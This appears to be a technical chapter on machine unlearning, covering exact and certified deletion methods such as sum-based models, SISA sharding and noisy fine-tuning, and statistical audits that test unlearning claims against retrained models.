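The running average is easy to correct because it is computed from only a total and a count, and neither depends on the order of the examples. An auditor can confirm this from the formula without testing any models. Designers can make other models checkable in the same way by planning for deletion before training.

Mercuri and colleagues propose that every unlearning algorithm come with a "certificate of unlearning", a set of claims that outsiders can recompute. It might contain a proof that the method is exact or that it satisfies an (ε, δ) bound. In practice it should also include enough material, such as source code, for auditors to repeat past deletions. Mercuri and colleagues consider experimental results useful but insufficient on their own. The auditor then has to read the proof and check whether the company's system meets its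 assumptions.

### Models computed from sums

Cao and Yang extend the idea of the running average to any learning algorithm that can be written as

model = Learn(Σ g₁(x), Σ g₂(x), …, Σ g_m(x)),

where each sum runs over all training examples x, and the designers choose the functions g before training. The company stores the m sums. To delete an example, it subtracts that example's value of each g from the corresponding sum and runs Learn again. The new sums are the ones it would have computed without the example, so the model is the same as a retrained one.

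The malware detector Zozzle works this way because it relies on counts. If 40 of 200 malicious scripts contain some feature, deleting one of those 40 changes the estimated frequency from 40/200 to 39/199. Zozzle also uses counts to decide which features to look at, and Cao and Yang's version repeats that choice after each deletion. They had to change only 21 lines of code in a reimplementation of the detector.

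Linear regression by least squares also has this form. Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a patient's stay in days, y, from the number of operations, x, with a line y = a + bx. Its four patients have the (x, y) values (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 10), and the fourth asks the hospital to delete their data. Each patient contributes a row (1, x) to a matrix X. The best-fitting weights w = (a, b) solve (XᵀX)w = Xᵀy, and both XᵀX and Xᵀy are sums over patients. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.

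| | XᵀX | Xᵀy | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four patients | [4, 6; 6, 14] | (16, 38) | y = −0.2 + 2.8x |
| Fourth patient's contribution | [1, 3; 3, 9] | (10, 30) | |
| After subtracting it | [3, 3; 3, 5] | (6, 8) | y = 1 + x |
| Refitting on the first three | [3, 3; 3, 5] | (6, 8) | y = 1 + x |

With d features, the hospital stores d² + d numbers regardless of the number of patients, and the subtraction takes about d² operations. Solving for the weights from scratch takes about d³ operations, but Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, point out that updating a factorization of the matrix reduces this to about d².

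The auditor has to check that the system uses the data only through the stored sums. Rounding can also leave a trace of a deletion. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, so adding and then deleting one enormous value can wipe out another person's contribution. The company can prevent this by rounding each contribution to a fixed number of decimal places and storing the sums as whole numbers, which computers add and subtract exactly.

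### Clustering, where retraining has several possible results

The k-means algorithm sorts data points into k groups. It starts from k randomly chosen centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each round's sums depend on the previous round's centres, so the designers cannot choose all the functions g in advance.

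Cao and Yang remove the deleted point from the latest sums and resume the rounds from the existing centres. They count the unlearning as complete if some retraining run could have produced the result. History independence is stricter because it also requires each possible result to be as likely as it would be under retraining.

The difference shows up with the points 0, 5, 9 and 11, two groups, and a random pair of the points as starting centres. Two of the six possible pairs lead to the groups {0} and {5, 9, 11}, and the other four lead to {0, 5} and {9, 11}. Deleting 11 leaves both groupings stable, so resuming changes nothing else.

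| | Ends with {0} and {5, 9} | Ends with {0, 5} and {9} |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all four points, delete 11, resume | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Train on 0, 5 and 9 only | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both results can occur in retraining, so the method passes Cao and Yang's test. But the deleted point has reversed the odds of the two results, so anyone who sees the groups {0, 5} and {9} has some evidence that the point existed.

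Ginart and colleagues require the distributions to be equal, including any intermediate results that the company saves. Their first method rounds the centres in every iteration to a grid with a random offset. When someone asks to delete a point, the company uses its saved results to check whether removing it would have changed any rounded centre. Removing one point from thousands barely changes their average, so the company usually only has to update its saved sums and counts. It retrains if a rounded centre would have changed or if the point was one of the starting centres.

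An auditor should check which random choices the company reuses when it retrains after a deletion. Suppose two grid offsets are equally likely and a deletion changes a rounded centre only under the second. If the company draws a new offset whenever a rounded centre changes, it will use the first offset three times out of four, while ordinary retraining would use it half the time. Keeping the saved offset avoids this bias.

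Their second method puts the points into random subsets, clusters each subset separately, and then clusters the resulting centres. After a deletion, only the affected subset and the final step have to be rerun. Ginart and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets, training once and then deleting 1,000 random points one at a time. On the largest dataset, with about a million points, the rounding method was 584 times as fast as retraining after every deletion, and the subset method was 71 times as fast. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each described by 784 numbers, the methods were only 2.2 and 25 times as fast. Rounding helps less there because any of a centre's 784 coordinates can cross a grid line. Both methods produced clusters that fitted the data less well, with a loss up to 16 percent higher for rounding and up to 44 percent higher for subsets.

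### Sharded training

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), a method by Bourtoule and colleagues, applies the idea of separate subsets to almost any model, including deep networks.

1. The company assigns each training example at random to one of S shards and splits each shard into R slices.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on. It saves a checkpoint before adding each slice.
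3. To answer a query, it takes a majority vote among the S models.
4. To delete an example, it takes the model for that example's shard back to the checkpoint from just before the example's slice, then retrains from there without the example.

The other models never used the example, and the new checkpoints replace the ones it affected. If the requests don't depend on anything the company has published, the whole saved state has the same distribution as it would after repeating the sharded training on the retain set. The reference procedure here is sharded training, not training one model on all the data.

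The proof depends on how the company fills the shards. Gupta and colleagues use a version that randomly decides, separately for each example, whether it goes into each shard, so deleting one example does not affect where the others belong. Cutting a shuffled list into equal parts doesn't quite match retraining. If a company splits four examples into two shards of two and later deletes two particular examples, one shard ends up empty one time in three, which never happens if the company splits the remaining two examples evenly from the start. The company would have to include the unequal shard sizes in its reference.

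With ten shards and 100,000 examples, one deletion requires retraining on about 10,000 examples. If the company handles K requests together, the expected number of examples left in the affected shards is N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K, where N is the size of the dataset and S is the number of shards.

| Requests in the batch | Expected number of shards affected | Examples to retrain on | Share of full retraining |
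|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9,999 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 40,946 | 41% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 65,122 | 65% |
| 30 | 9.6 | 95,731 | 96% |

Handling the 30 requests one at a time would require retraining on about 300,000 examples in total, so waiting to process them together saves work but delays the deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving work once a batch has more than about three requests per shard.

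Slicing saves less computation than sharding. With R slices per shard, a deletion takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard. This fraction is 0.7 for ten slices and never falls below two-thirds. With ten shards of ten slices each, an average deletion therefore takes about 7 percent of the computation of full retraining, and the company stores 100 sets of weights.

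Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which can make it less accurate. On simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network reached 76.15 percent accuracy, and sharding lowered this by 18.76 points on average. Averaging the models' predicted probabilities instead of counting votes recovered 1.68 of those points.

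The auditor looks for anything that carries information between shards. For example, the company might scale every image by an average computed over the whole dataset, or use training data to weight the models' votes. It would then have to correct the average or the weights after a deletion. If a patient's letters are spread over all ten shards, one deletion request means retraining every model, so it is better to keep each patient's letters in one shard.

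### How published models undermine the shards

The guarantee for SISA fails when people choose their deletions after seeing what the system does. Gupta and colleagues show this with a dataset that contains every example twice and a model that memorises, outputting the right label for any example in its training data and "don't know" for everything else. The company splits the data into three shards and publishes only the majority vote.

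If the two copies of an example land in different shards, two of the three models predict the right label and the vote is right. If both copies land in the same shard, two models output "don't know" and the vote is wrong. The vote is right for about two-thirds of the examples. Suppose that everyone whose example gets the right label asks for deletion. Each remaining pair then sits in a single shard, so the system gets all the remaining examples wrong. Retraining from scratch would redistribute the pairs and get about two-thirds of them right. No useful bound on this difference is possible, even though SISA is exact for deletion requests fixed in advance.

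Gupta and colleagues also attacked ordinary image classifiers whose individual models were public. Networks tend to be overconfident about examples they have trained on, so they guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label. They deleted the examples that seemed to belong to half of the shards, then checked whether the models for those shards had become less accurate than the others. After real retraining, those models would be less accurate half the time. The observed rates on three datasets differed clearly from one half.

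Their repair uses differential privacy to protect the random choices, not the training data. Each shard has its own random seed. The company keeps the models secret and answers queries by a noisy vote, designed so that changing any one seed would barely change the probabilities of the answers. People who see only those answers learn almost nothing about which examples are in which shard, so their requests are nearly independent of the shards, and the guarantee proved for fixed requests still approximately holds. The protection weakens as the company answers more queries, so after a limited number of them the company has to retrain everything with new seeds.

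The resulting guarantee is weak. In Gupta and colleagues' definition, e^α is the factor by which unlearning may raise the probability of an event, β is the additive allowance, and γ is the share of request histories for which the guarantee may fail. For k shards and a privacy level ε, α grows like ε²k, while β and γ shrink like e^(−ε²k/2), so they can't all be small. With 37 shards, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻¹⁴, and assuming the theorem's unspecified constants equal 1, β and γ are about 0.01, but e^α is about 10,000. If each answer has a privacy loss of 0.01, the company can give nine answers before it has to retrain. Even if every shard's model picked the same one of two labels, a standard noisy vote at that level would return that label only about 55 percent of the time.

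In the experiments, much less noise was enough to defeat the attack, and accuracy fell modestly. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack, so an auditor who needs a proof for adaptive requests can't rely on it.

### Convex models with added noise

Many simple models, such as logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label, have no small set of sums that determines the weights. But logistic regression has a convex loss, and a suitable penalty on large weights gives it a single minimum. After a deletion, the company can therefore move the weights most of the way to the new minimum and add noise to hide the remaining distance, as in *Descent-to-Delete*.

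A method by Guo and colleagues takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining data to estimate where its minimum lies. In least squares the curvature is the same everywhere, so the step gives exactly the weights that retraining would. In logistic regression the curvature changes with the weights, which leaves a small error. Neel and colleagues point out that the total error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, whereas the error of their own gradient steps stays bounded.

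How much noise is enough? The published weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, both after unlearning and after retraining. Only the centres of the two distributions differ, by at most

Δ = (8L/(mn)) · γ^I/(1 − γ^I).

As before, n is the number of examples, L is an upper bound on the steepness of the loss, m is its smallest curvature, γ is the rate at which gradient descent converges, and I is the number of steps per deletion. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Neel and colleagues' formula requires σ to be 4.9 times Δ.

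With 100,000 examples, L = 1, m = 0.1 and γ = 1/2, a single step per deletion leaves Δ = 0.0008, so σ must be about 0.004. Ten steps per deletion bring Δ below a millionth and σ down to about 0.000004. For a model with 1,000 weights, the noise vector would then have a length of roughly 0.0001, too small to matter for most purposes.

The auditor can recompute σ in a minute but should spend longer checking L, m and the largest curvature M, which determines γ. These values must hold for every possible record, however unusual. Companies usually ensure this by limiting the size of the inputs and weights and by adding a penalty to the loss, which guarantees a minimum value for m. The auditor should also check that every release uses new noise. If the company added the same noise before and after a deletion, anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and see exactly how the weights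 changed.

The formulas can be badly wrong if the loss is not convex. Sarmasarkar and colleagues took a Newton-style method that had been proved only for convex losses and tested it on a neural image classifier. They found that its ε was at least 142.5, which is effectively no guarantee.

### Neural networks with added noise

A neural network's loss can have many minima, and a small change in the data may lead training to a distant one. Researchers therefore can't assume in proofs about these models that the original and retrained weights are close. They have tried three ways to avoid needing that assumption.

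Langevin unlearning adds noise throughout the original training. After enough steps, the distribution of the weights depends only on the data, not on the starting weights. After a deletion, the company continues noisy training on the retain set until the distribution of the weights approaches the one for that set.

For example, suppose that at each step a single weight moves halfway to the average of the data and then receives some noise. With the data 1, 3 and 9, it eventually fluctuates around their average, 4.33. After 9 is deleted, the centre of the fluctuations moves towards the new average, 2. Its distance from 2 halves at every step and is 0.0023 after ten steps. The fluctuations hide this distance at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ if their standard deviation is at least 4.9 times the distance, or about 0.011.

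Rewind-to-delete, by Mu and Klabjan, goes back to a checkpoint from earlier in training, continues on the retain set, and adds noise at the end. Going back to the start would be complete retraining. From any later checkpoint, the noise has to cover the worst case, in which each further step multiplies the effect of the deleted data by up to 1 + ηM, where η is the learning rate and M the largest curvature. With ηM = 0.1, that is a factor of almost 14,000 over 100 steps, and the noise has to grow accordingly. The proof also assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, whereas most training uses small batches.

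Koloskova and colleagues object that both approaches restrict how the company may train the original model, and that both need a known limit on the curvature, which is hard to calculate for modern networks. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, works after any kind of training and with any loss. In the version with model clipping, each step goes as follows.

1. Take an ordinary training step on the retain set, with a penalty on large weights.
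2. If the list of weights, treated as a vector, is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.

Imagine running these steps twice, once from the original model and once from a model that never saw the forget set. After the second step the two sets of weights are at most 2C apart, no matter what the network did before. The noise then makes the two distributions overlap. For a fixed ε, each round multiplies the remaining δ by a factor θ below 1. With r = 2C/σ, the factor is

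θ = Q(ε/r − r/2) − e^ε · Q(ε/r + r/2),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Since δ is at most 1 at the start, T rounds bring it down to θ^T. These are the numbers of rounds needed for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ with C = 1.

| Noise per weight, σ | Factor θ | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.927 | 152 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | about 111,000 |

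Even σ = 0.5 adds a lot of noise. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 71, while the weight vector has a length of at most 1. The problem is worse in larger networks, because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Koloskova and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

Their other version limits the size of the gradients instead. In one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 30 noisy steps reduced the network's accuracy to almost nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set then overtook retraining from scratch within about one pass over the data, so the unlearned network evidently still contained something useful. This fine-tuning doesn't weaken the guarantee, since it never uses the forget set.

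The researchers deleted a random tenth of the data, then counted the total passes needed to reach a given accuracy. The network had about 20,000 weights.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 | 24 |

The relative savings were smallest at the highest accuracy target, 23 percent for gradient clipping and 20 percent for model clipping, and even that target is low for this dataset. Dolgova and Stich try to reduce the damage by adding the noise to one part of the weight space at a time.

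A company could instead train with differential privacy from the start, so that no person's data has much effect on the model and deletion requires no further work. But the guarantee weakens as more people are deleted, because ε for a group of k people is k times ε for one person. If ε is 0.01 per person, it rises to 1 after 100 people are deleted. Koloskova and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The model trained with differential privacy never exceeded 20 percent accuracy, even with ε = 50, whereas their own model reached 60 percent with ε = 1.

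That comparison used a network whose lower layers were pretrained on public photographs. The researchers froze those layers and trained only three new ones on top. Certified unlearning reached 60 percent accuracy in 32 passes, about 6 percent fewer than the 34 that retraining needed.

### What the guarantee covers in larger models

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues still described exact unlearning as largely impractical at scale. Existing schemes either work only for simple models or rely on sharding, and few certified methods apply to non-convex losses. A guarantee for a large network often covers only the part the company trained itself.

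| Demonstration | Trained under the guarantee | Type of guarantee | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourtoule and colleagues | Image networks with about 25 million weights each, trained from scratch | Exact for fixed requests | Choices made with the full dataset, such as hyperparameters |
| Koloskova and colleagues, small network | About 20,000 weights, trained from scratch | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Choices made with the full dataset |
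| Koloskova and colleagues, larger network | Three new layers | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ | The pretrained lower layers |
| Hu and colleagues | About 420,000 weights | Certified, using a stored training record | The pretrained network |

Freezing the pretrained part is legitimate if nobody can ask to have any of its training data deleted. Koloskova and colleagues say that their certification covers the whole model because the frozen layers are public and do not change. The assumption is much harder to defend for a language model trained on web text, which may include a patient's blog.

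Adapters make sharding practical for fine-tuning. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that a company adds to a frozen model. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. A low-rank adapter expresses the change to that matrix as a product BA, where B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. That makes 65,536 trainable weights, or 0.4 percent of the matrix. A company can split its fine-tuning data into ten shards, train one adapter on each, and store all ten in much less space than ten full models would need.

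It can then let the ten adapted models vote, as in SISA, or merge them into one by averaging the changes:

W = W₀ + (1/10) · (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₁₀A₁₀),

where W₀ is the frozen matrix. The merged model is again a sum, with one term per shard. After a deletion, the company retrains the adapter for the affected shard and recomputes W. This is exact for fixed requests, provided that each adapter depends only on its own shard and the company chose the merging rule without looking at the training data. Adaptive requests can cause the same trouble as in SISA, because the assignment to shards is still random.

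Dropping the affected adapter and averaging the other nine would be quicker, but it would discard everyone else's data in that shard. It also wouldn't match retraining on the remaining data, which would produce ten adapters. Anyone who inspected the stored files would find only nine and could conclude that someone with data in the tenth shard had asked for deletion.

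## Statistical tests against retrained models

Most unlearning methods for large networks have no proof, and the existing proofs often cover only part of the model. An auditor can still test a company's claim by experiment. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, note that researchers have not agreed on a scheme for such audits. Most proposals compare a collection of unlearned models with a collection of retrained ones.

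### From error rates to a bound on ε

The auditor runs training followed by unlearning many times, with new random choices each time, and runs the reference procedure equally often. The auditor then builds a distinguisher, a rule that classifies a model as unlearned or retrained. For example, the rule might label a model "unlearned" whenever it gives the text of a deleted letter more than a certain probability. The auditor chooses the rule using some of the models and measures its error rates on the rest. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unlearned models that the rule labels "unlearned", and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models that it labels "unlearned".

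Getting that label is an event like any other, so (ε, δ)-indistinguishability requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. It follows that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the rule labels 60 percent of unlearned models and 5 percent of retrained models "unlearned", and δ is 10⁻⁵, then ε is at least ln 12, or about 2.5, so a company's claim that ε = 1 would be false.

The formula uses the true rates, but the auditor has only estimates. Suppose the rule makes no mistakes on N retrained models. A rule with a false-positive rate of p would do this with probability (1 − p)^N, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/N. With 100 retrained models, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 3 percent. Even if the rule also correctly identifies every unlearned model, the lower bound on ε is at most ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5. With 1,000 retrained models it is at most 5.8, and each further factor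 of ten adds 2.3. Showing that ε is at least 10 takes about 66,000 retrained models. These limits apply even if the company did no unlearning and all its models reproduce the deleted letter.

Very small audits are uninformative. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried a test of this kind with ten runs, even a perfect score gave a bound of zero. If the runs are split evenly between the two kinds, the upper confidence limit on each error rate is about 52 percent, so a perfect score is compatible with random guessing.

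### What a passed test leaves open

A high bound refutes the company's claim, but a low bound may only mean that the sample missed a rare failure. Suppose one unlearned model in 1,000 recites the deleted letter and no retrained model does. The unlearning method then violates every guarantee with δ below 0.001, however large ε is. A sample of 100 unlearned models will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, and the auditor needs about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Checking a δ of 10⁻⁵ the same way would take about 300,000 models.

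The difficulty grows with the number of possible model behaviors. Suppose the auditor records each model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ different records. Suppose also that retrained models produce all of these records equally often, while unlearned models produce only a randomly chosen half of them, and the auditor doesn't know which half. The two distributions are very different, but the auditor can tell them apart only because repeated records appear sooner among the unlearned models. Repeats are rare in either collection until it has about 2⁵⁰ models, or 10¹⁵. No test can do better unless the auditor knows something about the missing half.

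Real models are not this contrived, and practical tests use regularities such as smoothness. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, prove that one family of tests reliably detects any difference above a certain size. In the most favourable case they cover, this size shrinks like N^(−1/6), where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes 64 times as many samples. Other tests may need fewer samples. They also tried a test on privacy algorithms with known faults. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it detected one of the faults in 9.5 percent of trials with 500 samples and in 17.5 percent with 5,000.

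### Differences that have nothing to do with the forget set

A sensitive test can also flag a model that never used the deleted data. Ribero and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, deleted ten random images by several simple methods, and compared the resulting models with retrained ones. They also tested models retrained from scratch with half as many steps or with a different batch size. The table gives the share of trials in which each test raised an alarm.

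| How the model was made | Differs from retrained models at ε = 0.1 | Closer to the original models than to retrained ones |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with half the steps | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining with another batch size | 40% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 10% | 100% |
| Training on random labels | 0% | 0% |

In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) calls the alarms about retrained models false positives. The alarms are statistically correct, because those models came from a different reference procedure. A company can avoid them by stating the batch size and number of steps in its claim, but that doesn't help if the unlearning method itself makes harmless changes to the model.

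As a solution, Ribero and colleagues propose a relative test that checks whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. Its results, shown in the last column, are nearly the reverse of the ordinary test's. One possible reason is that deleting ten images changes a classifier so little that the original models were already close to the retrained ones.

The relative test is weaker than history independence. A model passes if it has moved slightly more than halfway toward the retrained collection, or if it is far from both collections but a little nearer to the retrained one. The test also gives no value for ε. An auditor can use it to reject poor methods, but not to support an (ε, δ) claim.

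### Thousands of guesses about one model

Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid the limit of 3/N by getting many guesses from each training run. Their auditor sets aside a pool of examples for possible deletion and divides it into m batches.

1. In each run, the auditor picks half of the batches at random, trains on the retain set plus those batches, and then unlearns them. The other half of the pool never enters training.
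2. The auditor examines the unlearned model and chooses r batches to make guesses about, abstaining on the rest. Half of the guesses must be "unlearned" and half "never seen".
3. The overlap score is the number of correct guesses. Guessing at random gives r/2 on average.

This method needs no separate retrained models, because the batches held out of training serve as the comparison. The auditor first uses other runs of the same kind to measure, for each example, how confident models are in its correct label after unlearning it and when they have never seen it.

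Turning the score into a bound takes two steps. First, suppose the guarantee holds with δ = 0. The unlearned model is then within ε of one trained on the retain set alone, whichever batches the auditor picked, so any two choices lead to models within 2ε of each other. The guesses therefore satisfy local differential privacy, meaning that changing the secret choice changes the probability of any set of guesses by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

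The second step limits how often the auditor can be right. If there are M equally likely choices, the auditor can name the correct one with probability at most

e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + M − 1).

There are 20 ways to pick three batches from six, so a random guess would be right 5 percent of the time. If ε were 0.5, the auditor could identify the right three at most 12.5 percent of the time. The full formula also gives credit for partly correct guesses.

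With more batches, a single run can be very informative. Suppose the auditor guesses 600 of 1,000 batches correctly. Random guessing would score this high about once in six billion runs. The result refutes, with 95 percent confidence, every claim with δ = 0 and ε below about 9.7. The basic audit would need nearly 50,000 retrained models to do the same.

The restriction to δ = 0 excludes methods that add Gaussian noise, which never satisfy the definition with δ = 0 and a finite ε. With a positive δ, the published formula multiplies δ by the number of possible sets of guesses, which makes the result useless for large m. A cruder inequality works better when the auditor fixes a target score in advance. If chance reaches that score with probability p₀ and the guarantee holds, the auditor reaches it with probability at most e^(2ε)·p₀ + (1 + e^ε)·δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a score of 600 out of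 1,000 should occur at most once in about 27,000 runs, so it would still refute the claim.

### Results on photographs and Shakespeare

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested their auditor on a small CIFAR-100 image classifier with about 55 percent accuracy and on a network with 825,220 weights that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The image pool had 4,500 photographs. For methods without a valid proof, each photograph was its own batch, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses in each of ten test runs, after 50 preparatory runs. The text pool had 400 passages from 33 roles, and the auditor made 100 guesses per run. The table shows the lower bounds on ε.

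| Method | Photographs, random pool | Photographs, pool from mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Descent-ascent, with ascent in every second step | about 100 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Certified noisy fine-tuning | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

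Rewind-to-delete, the other certified method tested on photographs, also had very small bounds. The researchers describe a sharp gap between certified and heuristic methods, with heuristic bounds often above 50 or 60. This is true of the photographs, but no bound on the text exceeded 17.

By the paper's formula, a bound of 80 corresponds to about 66 percent correct among the 3,000 guesses. A separate ε of about 0.7 for each photograph would be enough to produce that accuracy. The bound is so high because it covers the deletion of 2,250 photographs at once, and small traces of each one add up. It refutes a claim about deleting any set of that size, but is much weaker evidence about a single person's request.

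The audit also assumes that the observer knows the initial weights and the shuffling order. As explained earlier, the true ε of an inexact method that adds no noise is then infinite, or close to it if rounding and random choices during unlearning hide some of the difference from a retrained model. The finite numbers in the table therefore measure how well the attack worked. The 0.2 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare probably means that the auditor missed a violation.

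The contrast with certified methods comes partly from how the researchers tested them. They divided the pool into only six batches for those methods, because added noise makes single photographs too hard to detect. Even 100 perfect runs would then give a bound of only about 3.2, whereas the tests of heuristics could have shown values above 1,000. Gradient ascent scored as high as 90 with single photographs but only 1.3 with batches of 500, so the fairer comparison is between roughly 1 for gradient ascent and 0 for the certified methods. The noisy method's result stayed near zero even when its certificate allowed an ε of 100,000, which suggests that the certificate is very loose, the auditor is weak, or both. The classifier for rewind-to-delete, trained as its proof requires, was right only about 4 percent of the time, so it had learned little that could be removed.

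Adding ten times as much noise reduced the bound for the Newton-style method from 142.5 to 0.2, but it also reduced test accuracy from 51 to 19 percent.

Simple models offer a better check on the auditor because their ε is easier to calculate. For a linear regression with noise added to its weights and a certified ε of 10, the audit gave a bound of about 2.5. For a Newton method on a one-dimensional problem with a certified ε of 100, it gave about 2.3. These bounds were estimated by fitting normal distributions to 50 models of each kind and drawing 200,000 samples from the fitted distributions, so they depend on the fit being accurate far out in the tails.

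### Scores for individual examples

Other audits measure each forgotten example separately. U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts a likelihood-ratio attack called LiRA. The auditor trains many comparison models, called shadow models. The auditor trains some of them on the example and then applies the unlearning method to remove it, and trains the others without it. For each model the auditor records φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the example's correct label, and then fits a normal distribution to each group's φ values.

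Suppose φ averages 2 among the unlearned models and 1 among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the model under audit is 92 percent confident, φ is about 2.5, which is 2.7 times as likely under the "unlearned" curve as under the other. Repeating this over many models gives the error rates for the ε formula. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied U-LiRA to 256 small linear models after exact deletions, and it did no better than chance, which is the correct result for exact deletions.

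The test takes a lot of computation because the auditor needs enough models to fit both curves. Gu, He and Chen (2025) report in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* that standard LiRA typically uses 512 shadow models and takes about 4.8 hours of GPU time per CIFAR-10 image. Their faster version, A-LiRA, cuts the time by 88 percent by training only two shadow models and showing each of them many flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the image. But A-LiRA measures the spread across altered copies of one image, while history independence concerns the spread across training runs. Gu and colleagues also suggest requiring ln(TPR/FPR) to stay below a small value such as 0.01 for deleted examples. If both rates are near one half, confirming this for even one distinguisher would take roughly 50,000 models of each kind.

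The 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition scored entries in a similar way. For each forgotten example, the organisers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned models with those of 512 retrained models and estimated an ε from the best of several simple attacks. An example's score halved with every increase of 0.5 in ε. The organisers averaged these scores and multiplied the result by the unlearned models' accuracy relative to that of the retrained models, to penalise entries that forgot the examples by damaging the model.

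KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins", measures the distance between the two distributions of φ without requiring a threshold. In the U-LiRA example, the two curves have a KL divergence of 0.5. Researchers usually estimate KLoM from about 100 models of each kind, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues did in their tests of gradient ascent. It describes typical behaviour well, but 100 models are too few to reveal rare failures, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ε for every event.

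Tu, Hu and Ma's cryptographic-game framework includes the SWAP test, which needs no retrained models. The auditor takes two sets of examples, F and T. In one run, the company trains on F and then unlearns it, while T stays out of training. In the other, the sets swap roles. The auditor uses an attack to distinguish the deleted set from the unused one and averages the attack's advantage over both runs.

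Exchanging F and T removes a common source of error. Suppose the photographs in F are easier than those in T, so the attack picks F as the deleted set 10 percentage points more often, even for a model that never saw either set. The attack's advantage is then +10 points in one run and −10 in the other, which average to zero. Full retraining therefore gets a perfect expected score against any attack.

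| Measurement | What the auditor compares | Retrained models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic audit | Error rates of one distinguisher | About 3e^ε to show a given ε |
| U-LiRA | Confidence in one example after unlearning it or never seeing it | Usually hundreds |
| Competition score | Estimated ε for each forgotten example | About 512 |
| KLoM | Whole distribution of confidence for each example | About 100 |
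| Relative test | Distances to the retrained and original models | Enough to sample the distribution |
| SWAP test | Deleted and unused examples that exchange places | None |
| Random batches with abstention | Deleted and unused batches within each model | None |

Newer work has moved towards methods that need no retrained models. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* also avoids shadow models by looking for statistical dependence among a model's outputs on a subset of examples.

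### Failed attacks as evidence of forgetting

Many audits use a simpler form of membership inference, which tries to guess from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The auditor trains an attack to separate ordinary training examples from new ones, applies it to the forget set, and counts each example it classifies as new as successfully unlearned. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that this is a mistake because unlearned examples may resemble neither group.

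Suppose φ is about 4 for training examples and about 1 for new ones, and the attack uses a threshold of 2.5. Gradient ascent has lowered φ for a deleted record to −3. The attack classifies the record as new, but no retrained model would misclassify it with such high confidence, so a comparison with retrained models would reveal the difference.

Their theorem bounds the attack's error on the forget set by the sum of its training error, a sampling term and √(D/2), where D measures how much the forget set differs from the attack's training data. They conclude that the extra error is unavoidable, but an upper bound only limits how large an error can be. For example, if every properly forgotten record had a φ of exactly 1, D could be infinite and the attack would still classify all of them correctly.

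Sun and colleagues propose measuring the forget set as a whole. They treat the distribution of its features as a mixture of training data (weight 1 − ρ) and new data (weight ρ), and report ρ as the share forgotten. The better of their two versions, SMI-M, takes about four seconds, compared with 41 minutes to train one shadow model. It needs about 20 examples per class, so an auditor can't use it to check a single person's record.

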